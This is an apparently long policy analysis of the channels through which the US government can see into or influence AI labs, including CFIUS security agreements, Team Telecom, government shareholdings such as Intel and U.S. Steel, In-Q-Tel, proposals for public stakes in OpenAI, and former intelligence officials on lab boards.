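The Treasury chairs CFIUS, whose nine members include the Departments of Defense, Justice, Commerce and Energy. The committee can review any deal that would give a foreign person control of a US business. It can also review some minority investments in sensitive businesses, such as those that develop export-controlled technology or hold certain personal data on more than a million people. The investment must give the investor a board seat, access to non-public technical information, or a say in decisions about the sensitive technology or data. An AI lab could count as sensitive because of its technology or its users' data, but not every lab will, partly because export controls on AI models keep changing.

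The Gulf fund owns 6% of the example lab and has no votes. CFIUS probably cannot review this stake unless the fund also gets something like private technical briefings. If the fund raised its stake to 25%, with votes and a board seat, CFIUS could review the deal as long as the lab counted as sensitive. The parties would then have to file at least 30 days before closing, because a foreign government owns the fund.

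Most other filings are voluntary. According to its annual report for 2025, CFIUS has 45 days to review a full notice and can take another 45 to investigate. If it refers the deal to the president, he has 15 days to decide whether to block it. Once CFIUS clears a deal, it can't normally reopen the case unless the parties misled it or materially breached a security agreement.

A company that doesn't file has no such protection, because CFIUS's power to review the deal never expires (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report*, 2026). In 2025 the committee identified thousands of possible unreported deals, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine.

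### What a national security agreement contains

If CFIUS finds a risk that other laws don't resolve, it can propose a national security agreement, a contract in which the parties accept safeguards in return for approval. The parties can negotiate the terms, but CFIUS's deadlines put pressure on them. Those that need more time usually ask to withdraw their notice and file again. Parties withdrew 61 of the notices filed in 2025, mostly after CFIUS had informed them of a risk, and refiled 51. In seven cases they abandoned the deal because CFIUS couldn't identify adequate safeguards or they refused the ones it proposed. A lab that urgently needs money for computing power would be in a weak position to hold out for better terms.

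The committee's examples of terms from 2025 include:

- The government approves a security officer, a director or a board observer.
- Only authorised people may use certain technology, systems or facilities, and the company restricts its communications with the investor.
- Certain equipment stays in the United States, and the company can't move its data storage if the government objects.
- The company pays for independent audits, and outside monitors may watch its compliance.
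- Officials can inspect the company, which must also report suspected violations.
- The company keeps supplying the government for a set period and consults it before certain business decisions.

Some of these terms resemble the FOCI instruments, but a company can be subject to them without having or wanting a clearance. Complying with them also takes money and management time. Reed Smith's *CFIUS Annual Report for 2025* warns companies to budget for security committees, approved directors and strict separation of their systems.

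### Monitoring and fines

CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions at the end of 2025. Its agencies made 40 site visits that year, down from 79 in 2024, according to Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*. During these visits, officials interviewed executives and ordinary staff, inspected records and systems, and checked who could get into rooms and computers. At that rate, they would need almost six years to visit every company once, though written reports and outside monitors provide some oversight between visits.

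The Trump administration wants fewer open-ended agreements. In February 2025 its investment policy called for "concrete actions that companies can complete within a specific time". But A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* notes that CFIUS ended only 23 agreements that year, compared with 25 the year before. Fenwick's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* concludes that the policy hasn't yet meaningfully changed the committee's practice.

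Torres Trade Law's *Treasury Releases 2024 CFIUS Annual Report* mentions a November 2024 rule that raised the penalties for breaking an agreement. The maximum for each breach is now $5 million, or the value of the deal or of the offender's stake if either is higher.

The largest fine CFIUS has announced, $60 million in August 2024, was against T-Mobile, a US phone company with a German majority owner. CFIUS found that T-Mobile had violated its 2018 agreement in 2020 and 2021 by failing to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and reporting some incidents late. T-Mobile said the problem affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests.

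CFIUS disclosed no fines for 2025, which doesn't prove that it imposed none, as Pillsbury cautions.

### Conditions on AI and chip companies

Outsiders rarely learn which AI companies have signed such agreements. By law, CFIUS must keep filings confidential, including the fact that a company has filed. Its report counts 17 notices in 2025 for makers of semiconductors and other electronic components, up from four in 2024, and six for data processing and hosting companies, but does not name the companies. An AI lab might be counted under software or scientific research.

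Some cases become public because a company discloses them. Cerebras, a US maker of AI chips, said in its 2024 share prospectus that it had notified CFIUS of an investment by G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company. Cerebras made G42's shares non-voting, and in March 2025 it announced that CFIUS had cleared the investment. A company may ease a review by limiting the investor's rights, as it can under the FOCI rules.

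Other cases become public when the president acts. In January 2026 President Trump ordered HieFo to sell the chip business it had bought from the US company Emcore in 2024, saying that a Chinese citizen controlled HieFo. The price was only about $3 million, so the government can review even small deals after they close.

### Team Telecom

In telecommunications, the government's leverage comes from licences. A company needs one from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to carry international calls or land an undersea cable in the United States. If the applicant has significant foreign owners, the FCC usually asks a group of security agencies, known as Team Telecom, for advice.

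The group worked informally for about two decades. More than 100 FCC licensees had signed agreements with it by 2020, according to Skadden's *Executive Order Seeks to Modernize* (2020). In April 2020, President Trump made it an official committee through Executive Order 13913 (White House, *Executive Order Establishing the Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation*). The attorney general chairs the committee, and the secretaries of defense and homeland security are the other permanent members. The Director of National Intelligence writes a threat assessment for each case.

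The committee has 120 days for a first review and up to 90 more for a second. The 120 days start only when the chair decides the applicant has answered all the questions, so the process can take much longer. The committee can advise the FCC to grant the licence, refuse it or attach a security agreement.

The formal committee can also vote to review an existing licence. Oriishi, who compared FCC licence records from 2001 to 2022, found that it could reassess old agreements and seek to revoke licences without one, which the informal group couldn't do. In the same week as the order, the agencies recommended revoking China Telecom's US authorisations (Morrison Foerster, 2020), partly because the company had broken its existing agreement. The FCC revoked them in October 2021.

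Most AI labs don't need these licences, but some of their parent companies do. In 2021 Google signed a Team Telecom agreement for an undersea cable across the Pacific.

### What Global Crossing agreed to in 2003

Global Crossing's fibre-optic network connected 27 countries when the company went bankrupt in 2002. Two Asian companies then agreed to buy a majority stake. The Washington Post article *Agreements with private companies protect U.S. access to cables’ data for surveillance* (Timberg and Nakashima, 2013) describes how the Hong Kong buyer withdrew under pressure from Team Telecom. Officials worried that the Chinese government might learn about US surveillance requests. The other buyer, ST Telemedia, which ultimately belonged to Singapore's government, went ahead alone and paid $250 million for a 61.5% stake.

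In return, the companies signed an agreement with the FBI and the Departments of Justice, Defense and Homeland Security in September 2003. The FCC's *Organizational Charts*, a file of appendices on the sale, includes the full text.

Global Crossing had to keep its US network equipment in the United States and control it from operations centres there. Messages that began or ended in the United States had to pass through a facility on US soil where the government could conduct surveillance with a court order or other legal authority. The company promised technical help but kept any legal right it had to resist an order.

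The agreement also required the general counsel and the heads of network operations, security and human resources to be resident US citizens who held or applied for clearances, and the agencies could object to any of them. An outside firm screened everyone who could monitor customers' messages or see their records. The agencies could ask for the results, run their own checks and have the company remove anyone they rejected. The security officer generally couldn't tell even the chief executive about surveillance orders.

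Half of the directors ST Telemedia nominated had to be independent US citizens with at least provisional security clearances. The agencies could reject candidates, and the board couldn't discuss matters covered by the agreement without at least one of these directors present. Normally, one of them also had to approve new network equipment.

To check how the company was carrying out the agreement, officials could visit any part of the US network on 30 minutes' notice and demand information about its security measures at any time. The company also paid for an annual independent audit, described its network to the agencies within 30 days of the sale and sent them updates every quarter. If it broke the agreement, the agencies could go to court, ask the FCC to revoke its licences or seek to bar it from government contracts.

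The company could ask to suspend the agreement once no foreign owner controlled it or held 10% or more, but the agencies could refuse. In 2011 ST Telemedia sold Global Crossing to Level 3, a company based in Colorado, and kept a minority stake. The agencies then negotiated a new agreement and told the FCC they had no objection to the sale if compliance with it was a condition (U.S. Department of Justice, 2011). They filed this petition on 26 September, and the FCC approved the sale three days later (FCC, *Level 3 and Global Crossing*, 2011).

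### How much the agreement proves about surveillance

Timberg and Nakashima wrote their article weeks after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked documents about the NSA. They describe the agreement alongside a leaked slide about collecting data from fibre-optic cables, and conclude that Team Telecom made sure foreign ownership didn't weaken this surveillance. But they state that such agreements "do not authorize surveillance". Their sources said the agreements ensured companies had secure systems ready when the government made a request.

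The text supports that narrower account. It required a place for surveillance, along with cleared staff to handle the orders. It doesn't show how often the agencies used them or whether the NSA collected data in bulk.

The agreement also leaves out some of the traffic that interested the NSA most. The clause on surveillance facilities doesn't cover foreign messages that merely pass through the United States, which Michael Hayden, then the agency's director, called "the real gold" of its programme. The definition of the US network excludes equipment used only to run undersea cables outside the country. The NSA may have had other ways to collect this traffic, but the agreement isn't evidence of them. In August 2013 the press reported on British intelligence documents from 2009 that listed Global Crossing among companies helping Britain tap cables, but that was also a separate arrangement.

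The case is stronger evidence of how the government gets access. People familiar with the process told the reporters that the FCC had held up approvals for many months while Team Telecom negotiated terms that went beyond the wiretapping laws. Andrew Lipman, a lawyer who had represented Global Crossing, compared the talks to "negotiating with the Motor Vehicle Department". In *US Surveillance and Fiber Optic Cables*, Rosenzweig (2013) also saw the government's power over the takeover as leverage for continued access to the network.

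### TikTok: inspecting code and controlling updates

TikTok is the case closest to an AI lab, because its recommendation algorithm is a trained model and officials worried about who could change it. In 2022 its Chinese parent, ByteDance, negotiated a draft agreement with CFIUS. Under the draft, a separate US unit would hold American users' data, and the cloud provider Oracle would host the service, inspect the source code and build the app from the code it had checked.

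Forbes obtained a copy of the draft in 2023 and reported that it would also have let officials examine TikTok's US servers and records with little or no notice, veto some executives and, in some circumstances, temporarily shut down the app. The government still rejected the plan because it doubted that anyone could verify compliance. It told a court that TikTok had about 2 billion lines of code, which Oracle would need three years to review. In 2024, Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban.

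The final deal, from January 2026, closely resembles the earlier plan (Fortune, 2026), though ByteDance owns only 19.9% of the new joint venture. According to *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, the announcement as published by the investor Silver Lake, the venture will retrain, test and update the algorithm using US data. Oracle will store the algorithm in its cloud and help with ongoing source code review, and outside experts will audit the venture's data security.

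The announcement doesn't mention any right for US officials to inspect the servers or stop an update, though unpublished terms might include one. Oracle will have custody of the algorithm, but there is no public evidence that the government will. Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) reported that it wasn't fully clear who owned the algorithm. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investor in OpenAI and xAI, owns 15% of the venture, and one of its executives sits on the security committee.

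The plan would be harder to apply to an AI lab. A reviewer can read the software that trains and runs a language model, but reading a terabyte of weights won't reveal how the model behaves, and tests can miss hidden behaviour.

### What such an agreement would open at a lab

The table shows what terms from existing agreements could mean for the example lab if the Gulf fund buys its 25% stake and CFIUS demands safeguards.

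| Existing term | At the example lab | What the government gains |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with 30 minutes' notice (Global Crossing) | Officials could check who has access to the commercial weights | Insight into the lab's security |
| Quarterly network reports (Global Crossing) | Officials could learn which machines store and run the models | Insight into its infrastructure |
| Power to reject staff (Global Crossing) | Officials could decide who may handle the weights | Leverage over hiring |
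| A trusted host that checks updates (TikTok) | A cloud company would hold the weights and check new versions | Little direct access, because the host has custody |
| Continued supply (CFIUS) | The lab might have to keep selling to the Pentagon during a dispute | Leverage over its choice of customers |

The lab probably wouldn't face all of the conditions Global Crossing did, because US shareholders would still control it, whereas a foreign state was buying most of Global Crossing. CFIUS might only bar the fund from technical information and require an approved security officer and yearly audits.

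Even those milder terms could give the government a view of more of the lab's commercial work than a facility clearance does. A DCSA inspector who asks about the commercial cluster has to connect the question to classified information. An official enforcing a CFIUS agreement wouldn't have to, because the agreement would be meant to keep the lab's own technology away from the fund. She could reasonably ask for a diagram of the cluster, the access logs and a list of every copy of the weights. She wouldn't need the weights themselves, and none of the terms above entitles her to them.

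A presidential order can go further. When President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business in 2020, he let officials inspect and copy records, and audit software and data, to verify compliance. A lab under a similar order might have to argue that its model weights are software, which officials could audit but not copy, rather than records.

### Who checks the inspectors?

These agreements provide many ways to check a company's compliance but few to check how the government uses its access. Global Crossing's auditor examined whether the company obeyed the rules, not whether officials used their visits only to check that it did. CFIUS also uses monitors and site visits to check companies' compliance.

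The agreements do set some limits. The Global Crossing agreement tied visits to compliance and included a reminder to officials that unlawful disclosure of company information was a crime. But it also let the agencies share what they learned with others for the broad purposes of protecting public safety, law enforcement or national security. Under those terms, an official who saw the layout of a lab's data centre during an ownership review could probably pass it to an intelligence agency.

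Under the 2020 order on Team Telecom, which has a similar structure, companies' information normally stays with the committee's members and advisers, but the chair may share it with other government bodies that promise not to pass it on. The order creates no rights a company could enforce in court.

Global Crossing could in principle have sued the agencies for breaking their side of the agreement, but the agreement preserved the government's sovereign immunity, which might have defeated the suit. The agreement also gave customers no rights. Congress and inspectors general can investigate misuse, but they would first have to hear about it. The security officer would be the most likely to notice misuse, but needs the agencies' approval to hold the job.

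A lab could ask for better protection before it signs. The agreement could bar officials from copying weights, require a record of everything they look at, and let an independent reviewer with a clearance check whether that record fits the agreed purpose of the access. The government might accept these terms because it could still check on the fund.

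## Government shareholdings and state venture capital

A government can restrict a company's foreign owners through a security agreement, and it can also take a stake in the company. The Trump administration had stakes in 41 companies by December 2026, according to a Cato Institute count cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. No frontier AI lab is known to be among them, though OpenAI has reportedly offered the government a stake.

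### What an owner can see and block

The size of a stake says little about the owner's power, which depends on the rights attached to the shares:

- A vote lets an owner help choose directors and approve major changes such as mergers.
- A director votes on strategy, budgets and the choice of chief executive, and can read most of the company's confidential papers.
- A board observer attends meetings and reads the papers but can't vote. The company can usually ask her to leave for sensitive items.
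- Information rights entitle an investor to documents such as budgets and accounts.
- A veto lets an owner stop certain decisions, however few shares it holds.
- A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price.

Intel, OpenAI and Anthropic are all incorporated in Delaware, where any shareholder with a proper purpose can ask to inspect some company records. Since a 2025 change in the law, these have mostly been minutes, board papers and accounts. They would almost certainly not include model weights or training code.

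A board seat gives an investor much more information. Delaware courts generally presume that an investor who puts a representative on a board may see the information that representative receives. If an agency filled one of the example lab's nine seats, it could read about the next model in board papers months before the model's release.

Ordinary shares may give an owner no say in who runs a lab. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors, so a government with 5% of the ordinary shares couldn't elect a director.

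### Five government stakes compared

| Company | Government's stake | What the government can see | What it can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Up to 9.9%, and a warrant for about 5% more | What other shareholders can see | Very little directly |
| MP Materials | $400 million of preferred stock and a warrant, about 15% in all | Probably sales and output, through its purchase contracts | No general veto is publicly known |
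| U.S. Steel | One special share | Board papers, through its director | Some plant closures, moving production abroad, cuts to promised investment |
| ByteDance's main Chinese unit | 1% | Board papers, through its director | Uncertain, because its director has one of three votes |
| Weibo's main Chinese unit | 1% | Board papers, through its director | Some content decisions and fundraising |

**Intel.** Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the government agreed to pay $8.87 billion, already awarded to Intel in grants, for up to 433 million shares. About 275 million were due at closing. The other 159 million went into escrow, to be released as Intel receives payments for making secure chips for the government.

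*How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) values the US government's stake in Intel at $27.1 billion at the share price of 1 December 2026. That figure includes shares in escrow, of which Intel had released only about 24 million by late September, according to *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). The shares the government had received were therefore worth about $18.7 billion.

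The US government has no seat on Intel's board and no special information rights. It must normally vote as the board recommends, which makes it harder for other shareholders to remove directors. It can vote freely on proposals that would breach the deal or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. That exception could matter in a dispute, but only on questions that shareholders vote on.

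The warrant may have more influence on Intel's decisions. It lets the government buy 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business, which manufactures chips. Intel could still sell control of that business, but at the 1 December share price of $62.54, the government could then gain about $10 billion by using the warrant, at the expense of Intel's other shareholders.

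In July 2025 the Pentagon became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. The Pentagon bought convertible preferred stock and a ten-year warrant. It would own 15% of the company if it converted the stock and exercised the warrant.

At the same time, the Pentagon guaranteed MP a minimum price for its main product for ten years and buyers for all the magnets from a planned factory. Officials presumably need MP's sales figures to settle payments under these agreements, so the agreements probably give the Pentagon more insight into MP and more leverage over it than its shares do.

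**U.S. Steel.** The government got its special share in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share pays no dividends but carries vetoes, which Trump or his designee controls while he is president and the Treasury and Commerce Departments control afterwards. The government also appoints one director. In September 2025 U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop supplying steel to its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened to use the share, according to press reports.

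A share like the one the government holds in U.S. Steel could let officials stop an AI lab from moving its data centres abroad, publishing its weights or ending its service to the Pentagon. But the government was able to demand that share because the company's sale to a foreign buyer needed its approval, so it would need other leverage over a lab that had no foreign buyer.

In April 2021 a company owned by three Chinese state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main domestic unit for about 2 million yuan ($300,000). The unit holds licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The investor appointed an internet regulation official to one of the unit's three board seats. According to press reports, he could vote on strategy, investments and senior executives' pay, and had a say in who ran content censorship.

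Weibo, a social media company, disclosed a similar 1% sale in 2020. It said the state investor's director could veto certain content decisions and future fundraising. A state investor later bought 1% of an Alibaba unit.

These stakes are in Chinese operating units, not the parent companies, so they don't automatically cover the whole business. But China's internet regulator, which licenses and punishes these companies, also helped set up the fund behind several of the stakes. A company's other directors may be reluctant to outvote one of the regulator's officials even if he has no veto.

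### In-Q-Tel and other state funds

The CIA founded In-Q-Tel in 1999 as a separate nonprofit company to find start-ups whose products could help intelligence agencies. The agencies describe their problems to In-Q-Tel through a CIA office. In-Q-Tel then looks for suitable start-ups and examines their technology, finances and customers.

When In-Q-Tel chooses a start-up, it usually signs two agreements with the company. Under the first, it buys a small stake or a warrant. Under the second, called a work programme, it pays the start-up to adapt its product for the government agencies In-Q-Tel serves, which test the result and may then buy it. In-Q-Tel has typically spent between $500,000 and $3 million on each company. It sometimes gets a board observer, but seldom enough shares to control the company.

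In 2003, for instance, In-Q-Tel backed Keyhole, a maker of three-dimensional maps. The US military's mapping agency used the software to support troops in Iraq. Google bought Keyhole the next year and turned its product into Google Earth. In-Q-Tel later sold its Google shares for about $2.2 million, so the software was probably worth far more to the government than the profit.

In-Q-Tel also learns about start-ups it never funds, some of which have few customers and have published almost nothing. Confidentiality agreements normally limit what it can pass on, but outsiders can't easily check whether it complies. Agencies do see the results of a work programme, including how the product performs and where it fails.

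In-Q-Tel's known AI holdings are mostly specialised firms. Primer, whose software summarises large numbers of reports, and Snorkel AI, which helps customers label training data, have both named In-Q-Tel as an investor. In-Q-Tel also invested early in Palantir. It isn't among the investors that OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI have named publicly. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports OpenAI's valuation as $1.25 trillion in November 2026. At that valuation, $3 million would buy 0.00024% of the company.

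The public record of In-Q-Tel's holdings is incomplete. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2016 that more than 100 of its roughly 325 investments were secret. In-Q-Tel could also learn about large labs from start-ups that sell them data or software.

Britain's National Security Strategic Investment Fund, set up in 2018 with the state-owned British Business Bank, backs technologies with both civilian and security uses. It invests directly and through private funds, and introduces companies to possible government customers. The NATO Innovation Fund has more than €1 billion from 24 NATO members, not including the United States. Its holdings include Fractile, a British designer of AI chips. The fund's managers choose the companies, so paying into the fund doesn't automatically let a member government see a start-up's technology.

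### Proposals for stakes in AI labs

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested public shareholdings to Trump in 2025, according to reporting by the news site NOTUS relayed in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI as Trump explores AI* (Thubron, 2026). In April 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and other businesses and give every citizen a share of the returns. By June, officials and several labs were discussing whether the labs would donate shares.

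A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders released on 18 June would go much further. It would impose a one-time tax, paid in shares, to give the public a half share of every AI company with annual sales above $200 million. Sanders estimates that the shares would be worth $7 trillion (Fortune, 2026). A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage them. *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders) proposes that the government have voting shares and as many seats on each board as the other owners.

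The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, notes that companies couldn't pay the tax with existing shares. To give the public a 50% stake, a company would have to issue as many new shares as it already had. If the bill covered the example lab, the Gulf fund's stake would fall from 6% to 3%. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027. Democrats won control of the next Congress, but a new version would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

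On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing giving the government a 5% stake. The stake was worth nearly $43 billion at the time and would be worth $62.5 billion at the November valuation. Altman wanted Google, Meta, Anthropic and other US developers to contribute 5% each to a fund modelled on Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. According to SAN, the fund would probably need an act of Congress. The proposal was still at an early stage, and news reports mentioned no board seat, veto or information rights.

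Instead of government shareholdings, Anthropic suggested paying Americans a "digital dividend" from taxes on AI companies (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake*). A source told Reuters that the company had not discussed a stake with the Trump administration (The Standard, *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake*, 2026).

In an interview published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising the leading labs. When asked why the government didn't take shares in them, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). News coverage up to early December doesn't report a deal with any frontier lab.

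By then Trump was also considering a stake in Nvidia, whose chips most labs depend on, though he hadn't raised the idea with the company. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued that Nvidia doesn't need government help, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026).

### Would the public gain a share or a voice?

Joseph Blasi, who teaches corporate governance at Rutgers University, argues that the public should share in AI profits because companies built the technology with public data, research and infrastructure. That is a good argument for giving people money, but a tax could also raise that money. The advantage of shares is that the public benefits if labs become far more valuable than anyone expects. But shares can also fall, as Intel's did by 56% between the end of June and the start of December.

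OpenAI's proposal would give the public a share of its profits but apparently no voice in its decisions. Sanders's bill would provide both, though commissioners chosen by the president and the Senate would speak for the public, and citizens would have no direct vote. The bill's directors would probably see plans for unreleased models, which could help them stop a dangerous release. But a president could choose commissioners who wanted the release to go ahead for military reasons.

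Ownership could also make officials more reluctant to regulate. If the public fund held 5% of OpenAI and a new safety rule reduced the company's value by a tenth, the fund would lose $6.25 billion on paper. Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, told CBS News that a government with shares is like a referee with a personal stake in the teams. OpenAI's rivals would have the most reason to complain if OpenAI were the only lab to give the government a stake.

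### Contracts, shares and pressure

An agency that wants to know what a lab is building would learn more from a contract than from ordinary shares. In its 2025 agreements, the Pentagon asks four labs to forecast the risks of near-term models, while its stake in Intel comes with no special right to information. OpenAI's o3 was installed on a government supercomputer at Los Alamos without the government owning shares in the company, and none of the five stakes in the table includes a right to a copy of a company's technology.

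Shares can last much longer than a contract. OpenAI says it can end its Pentagon agreement if the government breaks the terms, but it couldn't remove a shareholder that way. A special share with vetoes could therefore give the government more lasting influence over a lab than any purchase of its models. The terms at U.S. Steel are very different from Intel's passive ones, which critics overlook when they cite Intel to argue that government shareholdings are harmless.

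The Intel case also raises the question of how freely companies agree to such deals. In August 2025, a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to company notes quoted in Stan's *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (2026). According to a summary for the board, the lawyer said that the board could refuse, but that there would be consequences he couldn't predict. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate payment of the grants.

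Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute told WIRED that this was "straight-up coercion", according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Team's Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court*. The government owned no Intel shares yet, so its leverage came from unpaid grants and the president's hostility. A lab might likewise offer shares to improve its relations with officials who can delay its models. OpenAI postponed the wider launch of a model at the administration's request in June 2026, the month before the reports of its 5% offer, though the timing doesn't prove that one led to the other.

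The public learned about the pressure on Intel because a shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued the board and the Commerce Department, and a court unsealed some of the documents. A judge was due to hear the case on 10 December. OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing, and as a private company it publishes much less than Intel and has fewer shareholders who might sue. If it gave the government a stake before listing, outsiders might never see the terms unless the law establishing the public fund required them to be published.

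## Former intelligence and defence officials on lab boards

One of OpenAI's directors ran the National Security Agency (NSA) until 2024, though the US government doesn't choose the company's directors. Anthropic's advisers have included former leaders of the CIA, the NSA and the Pentagon. Critics suspect that former officials like these give the state a channel into the labs, while the labs say they need advice on security.

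### Who holds which post

OpenAI (2024) announced on 13 June 2024 that Paul Nakasone, a retired general, had joined its board. He had led the NSA and US Cyber Command, which defends military networks and attacks enemy ones. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Appoints Former Head Of US Cyber Command To Its Board* reports that he had retired that February. He also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can require fixes or delays before OpenAI releases a model. Inside Philanthropy still listed him as a member of the board and the committee in August 2026.

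In September 2026 the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI added Paul Christiano to its own board. He is a serving government adviser at the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will join the same safety committee and attend the company's board meetings without a vote. In his government job, he will stay out of all model evaluations and anything that concerns OpenAI.

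None of the seven directors that Anthropic listed in 2026 made a career in intelligence or defence, though Chris Liddell was once deputy White House chief of staff. But an independent trust elects most of the board, and two of the four trustees have defence ties. Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon, according to Anthropic. The trust added the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs in October. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government on defence. However, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the company's share prospectus that its founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

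Anthropic (2025) also set up an 11-member national security advisory council that included Fontaine. The other members included David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA; Dave Luber, who had run cybersecurity at the NSA; and Patrick Shanahan, a former acting secretary of defense. The council advises the company but has no vote on its decisions. Anthropic planned to add members, so the 2025 list may be out of date.

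Larger technology companies have made similar appointments. Amazon, which runs cloud services for classified data, put Keith Alexander, NSA director from 2005 to 2014, on its board in 2020. Meta appointed Dina Powell McCormick, a former deputy national security adviser, as a director in 2025 and made her its president in January 2026.

Labs also hire former officials as staff. In November 2026 OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as secretary of the Army earlier that year, as a senior counsellor (The Straits Times, *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role*, 2026). OpenAI's head of government business, Joseph Larson, once oversaw the Pentagon's Maven project and is still an intelligence officer in the Marine Corps Reserve (ExecutiveBiz, *Larson Joins Arkenstone Defense Board*). Anthropic's head of sales to civilian agencies came from the Department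 of Homeland Security.

### What a director sees, and whom he serves

As a member of the safety committee, Nakasone can presumably read test results for unreleased models and reports on how OpenAI protects its weights. Delaware law also lets a director inspect company records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's role, but this right is very unlikely to cover copying the weights. He has one vote, and the foundation can replace any of the company's directors at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

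Directors owe the company duties of care and loyalty, whatever jobs they held before. If Nakasone passed OpenAI's plans to a former NSA colleague without permission, he would breach his duty of loyalty, and the company could sue him if it found out. But he can openly favour working with the government. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh the company's mission alongside shareholders' returns. A director who sincerely believes that a stronger NSA is good for humanity could vote for a contract with it for that reason.

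Former officials normally lose access to classified information when they leave their jobs. If a new employer or agency sponsors them within about two years, they can usually regain their clearance without a full new investigation. An agency can also keep them on as consultants, or let former senior officials reread classified papers they handled in office.

It isn't publicly known whether Nakasone has a clearance today. If the company whose board he sits on has a facility clearance, DCSA must have either cleared him or agreed to exclude him from access to classified information.

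### The rules on leaving government

US law restricts what former officials can do for a new employer, mainly to stop them from exploiting their old connections.

| Who | What they can't do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Any former official | Try to influence the government for someone else on a specific contract or case they worked on | Life |
| Any former official | The same, for specific matters under their responsibility in their last year | Two years |
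| Senior officials | Try to influence their old agency for someone else on any official matter | One year |
| Retired three- and four-star officers | Lobby the Pentagon, or help others prepare to | Two years |
| People who held certain intelligence posts | Do security-related work for a foreign government, or for a company it controls or largely finances | 30 months without a waiver; permanently for a few states such as China and Russia |

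Nakasone's two-year lobbying ban would have ended in about February 2026. None of these rules stopped him from joining a US lab's board four months after he retired.

Most of the rules cover direct approaches to the government, so a former official can usually advise a lab behind the scenes. She can explain which office controls a budget and what its staff worry about, while someone else contacts that office. Driscoll's job seems to fit within these limits. OpenAI says he will help its teams understand what national security institutions need and focus particularly on US allies.

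The rules also apply mainly to a former official's efforts to influence the government, and they don't stop the government from learning about the lab through her.

Congress tightened the foreign-work rule in 2022, after former US intelligence operatives helped the United Arab Emirates hack phones and computers. The rule probably wouldn't keep a former intelligence official off the example lab's board, even if the Gulf fund raised its stake to 25%, because the fund would not control the lab or provide most of its money. A separate rule requires retired generals to get permission to work for a foreign government, but a US company with a foreign minority shareholder normally doesn't count as a foreign government.

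### Do these people give the state a channel?

Informal contact is the hardest route to test, because a phone call between old colleagues leaves no public record. There is no public evidence that Nakasone has passed OpenAI's secrets to the government. The Pentagon also gets information formally, through a contract that entitles it to briefings and risk forecasts. A director could add a frank account of internal disagreements, such as which colleagues doubt a military project and how hard they would fight it. This would help officials in a negotiation, but a contract is unlikely to require it.

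A shared outlook seems more likely, because people who spent decades in national security may see a lab's choices much as the Pentagon does. Yet in the best-documented case, Anthropic refused in early 2026 to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, even though it had Fontaine on its trust and former CIA, NSA and Pentagon leaders on its council. OpenAI, with Nakasone on its board, signed a classified agreement. But Google and xAI also accepted military terms that Anthropic wouldn't, so Nakasone's presence doesn't explain much. The companies' commercial interests and their leaders' views could account for the difference.

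Former officials also know whom to contact in government, and the evidence is better here because the labs openly hire for this knowledge. Larson's and Driscoll's jobs both involve connecting OpenAI with government customers. This knowledge mainly helps the lab, although a lab that learns what the military wants may well start to build it.

Research on defence contractors gives some idea of how common such hiring is. In 2008 GAO matched Pentagon personnel records with tax records and found 2,435 former senior and acquisition officials working for 52 contractors in 2006. It estimated that at least 422 of them could have worked on contracts that came under their former offices, and at least nine on contracts they had personally overseen. A 2021 update counted 1,718 former officials at 14 of the largest contractors. These figures show that the opportunity for favouritism is common, but they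 do not establish whether anyone used it.

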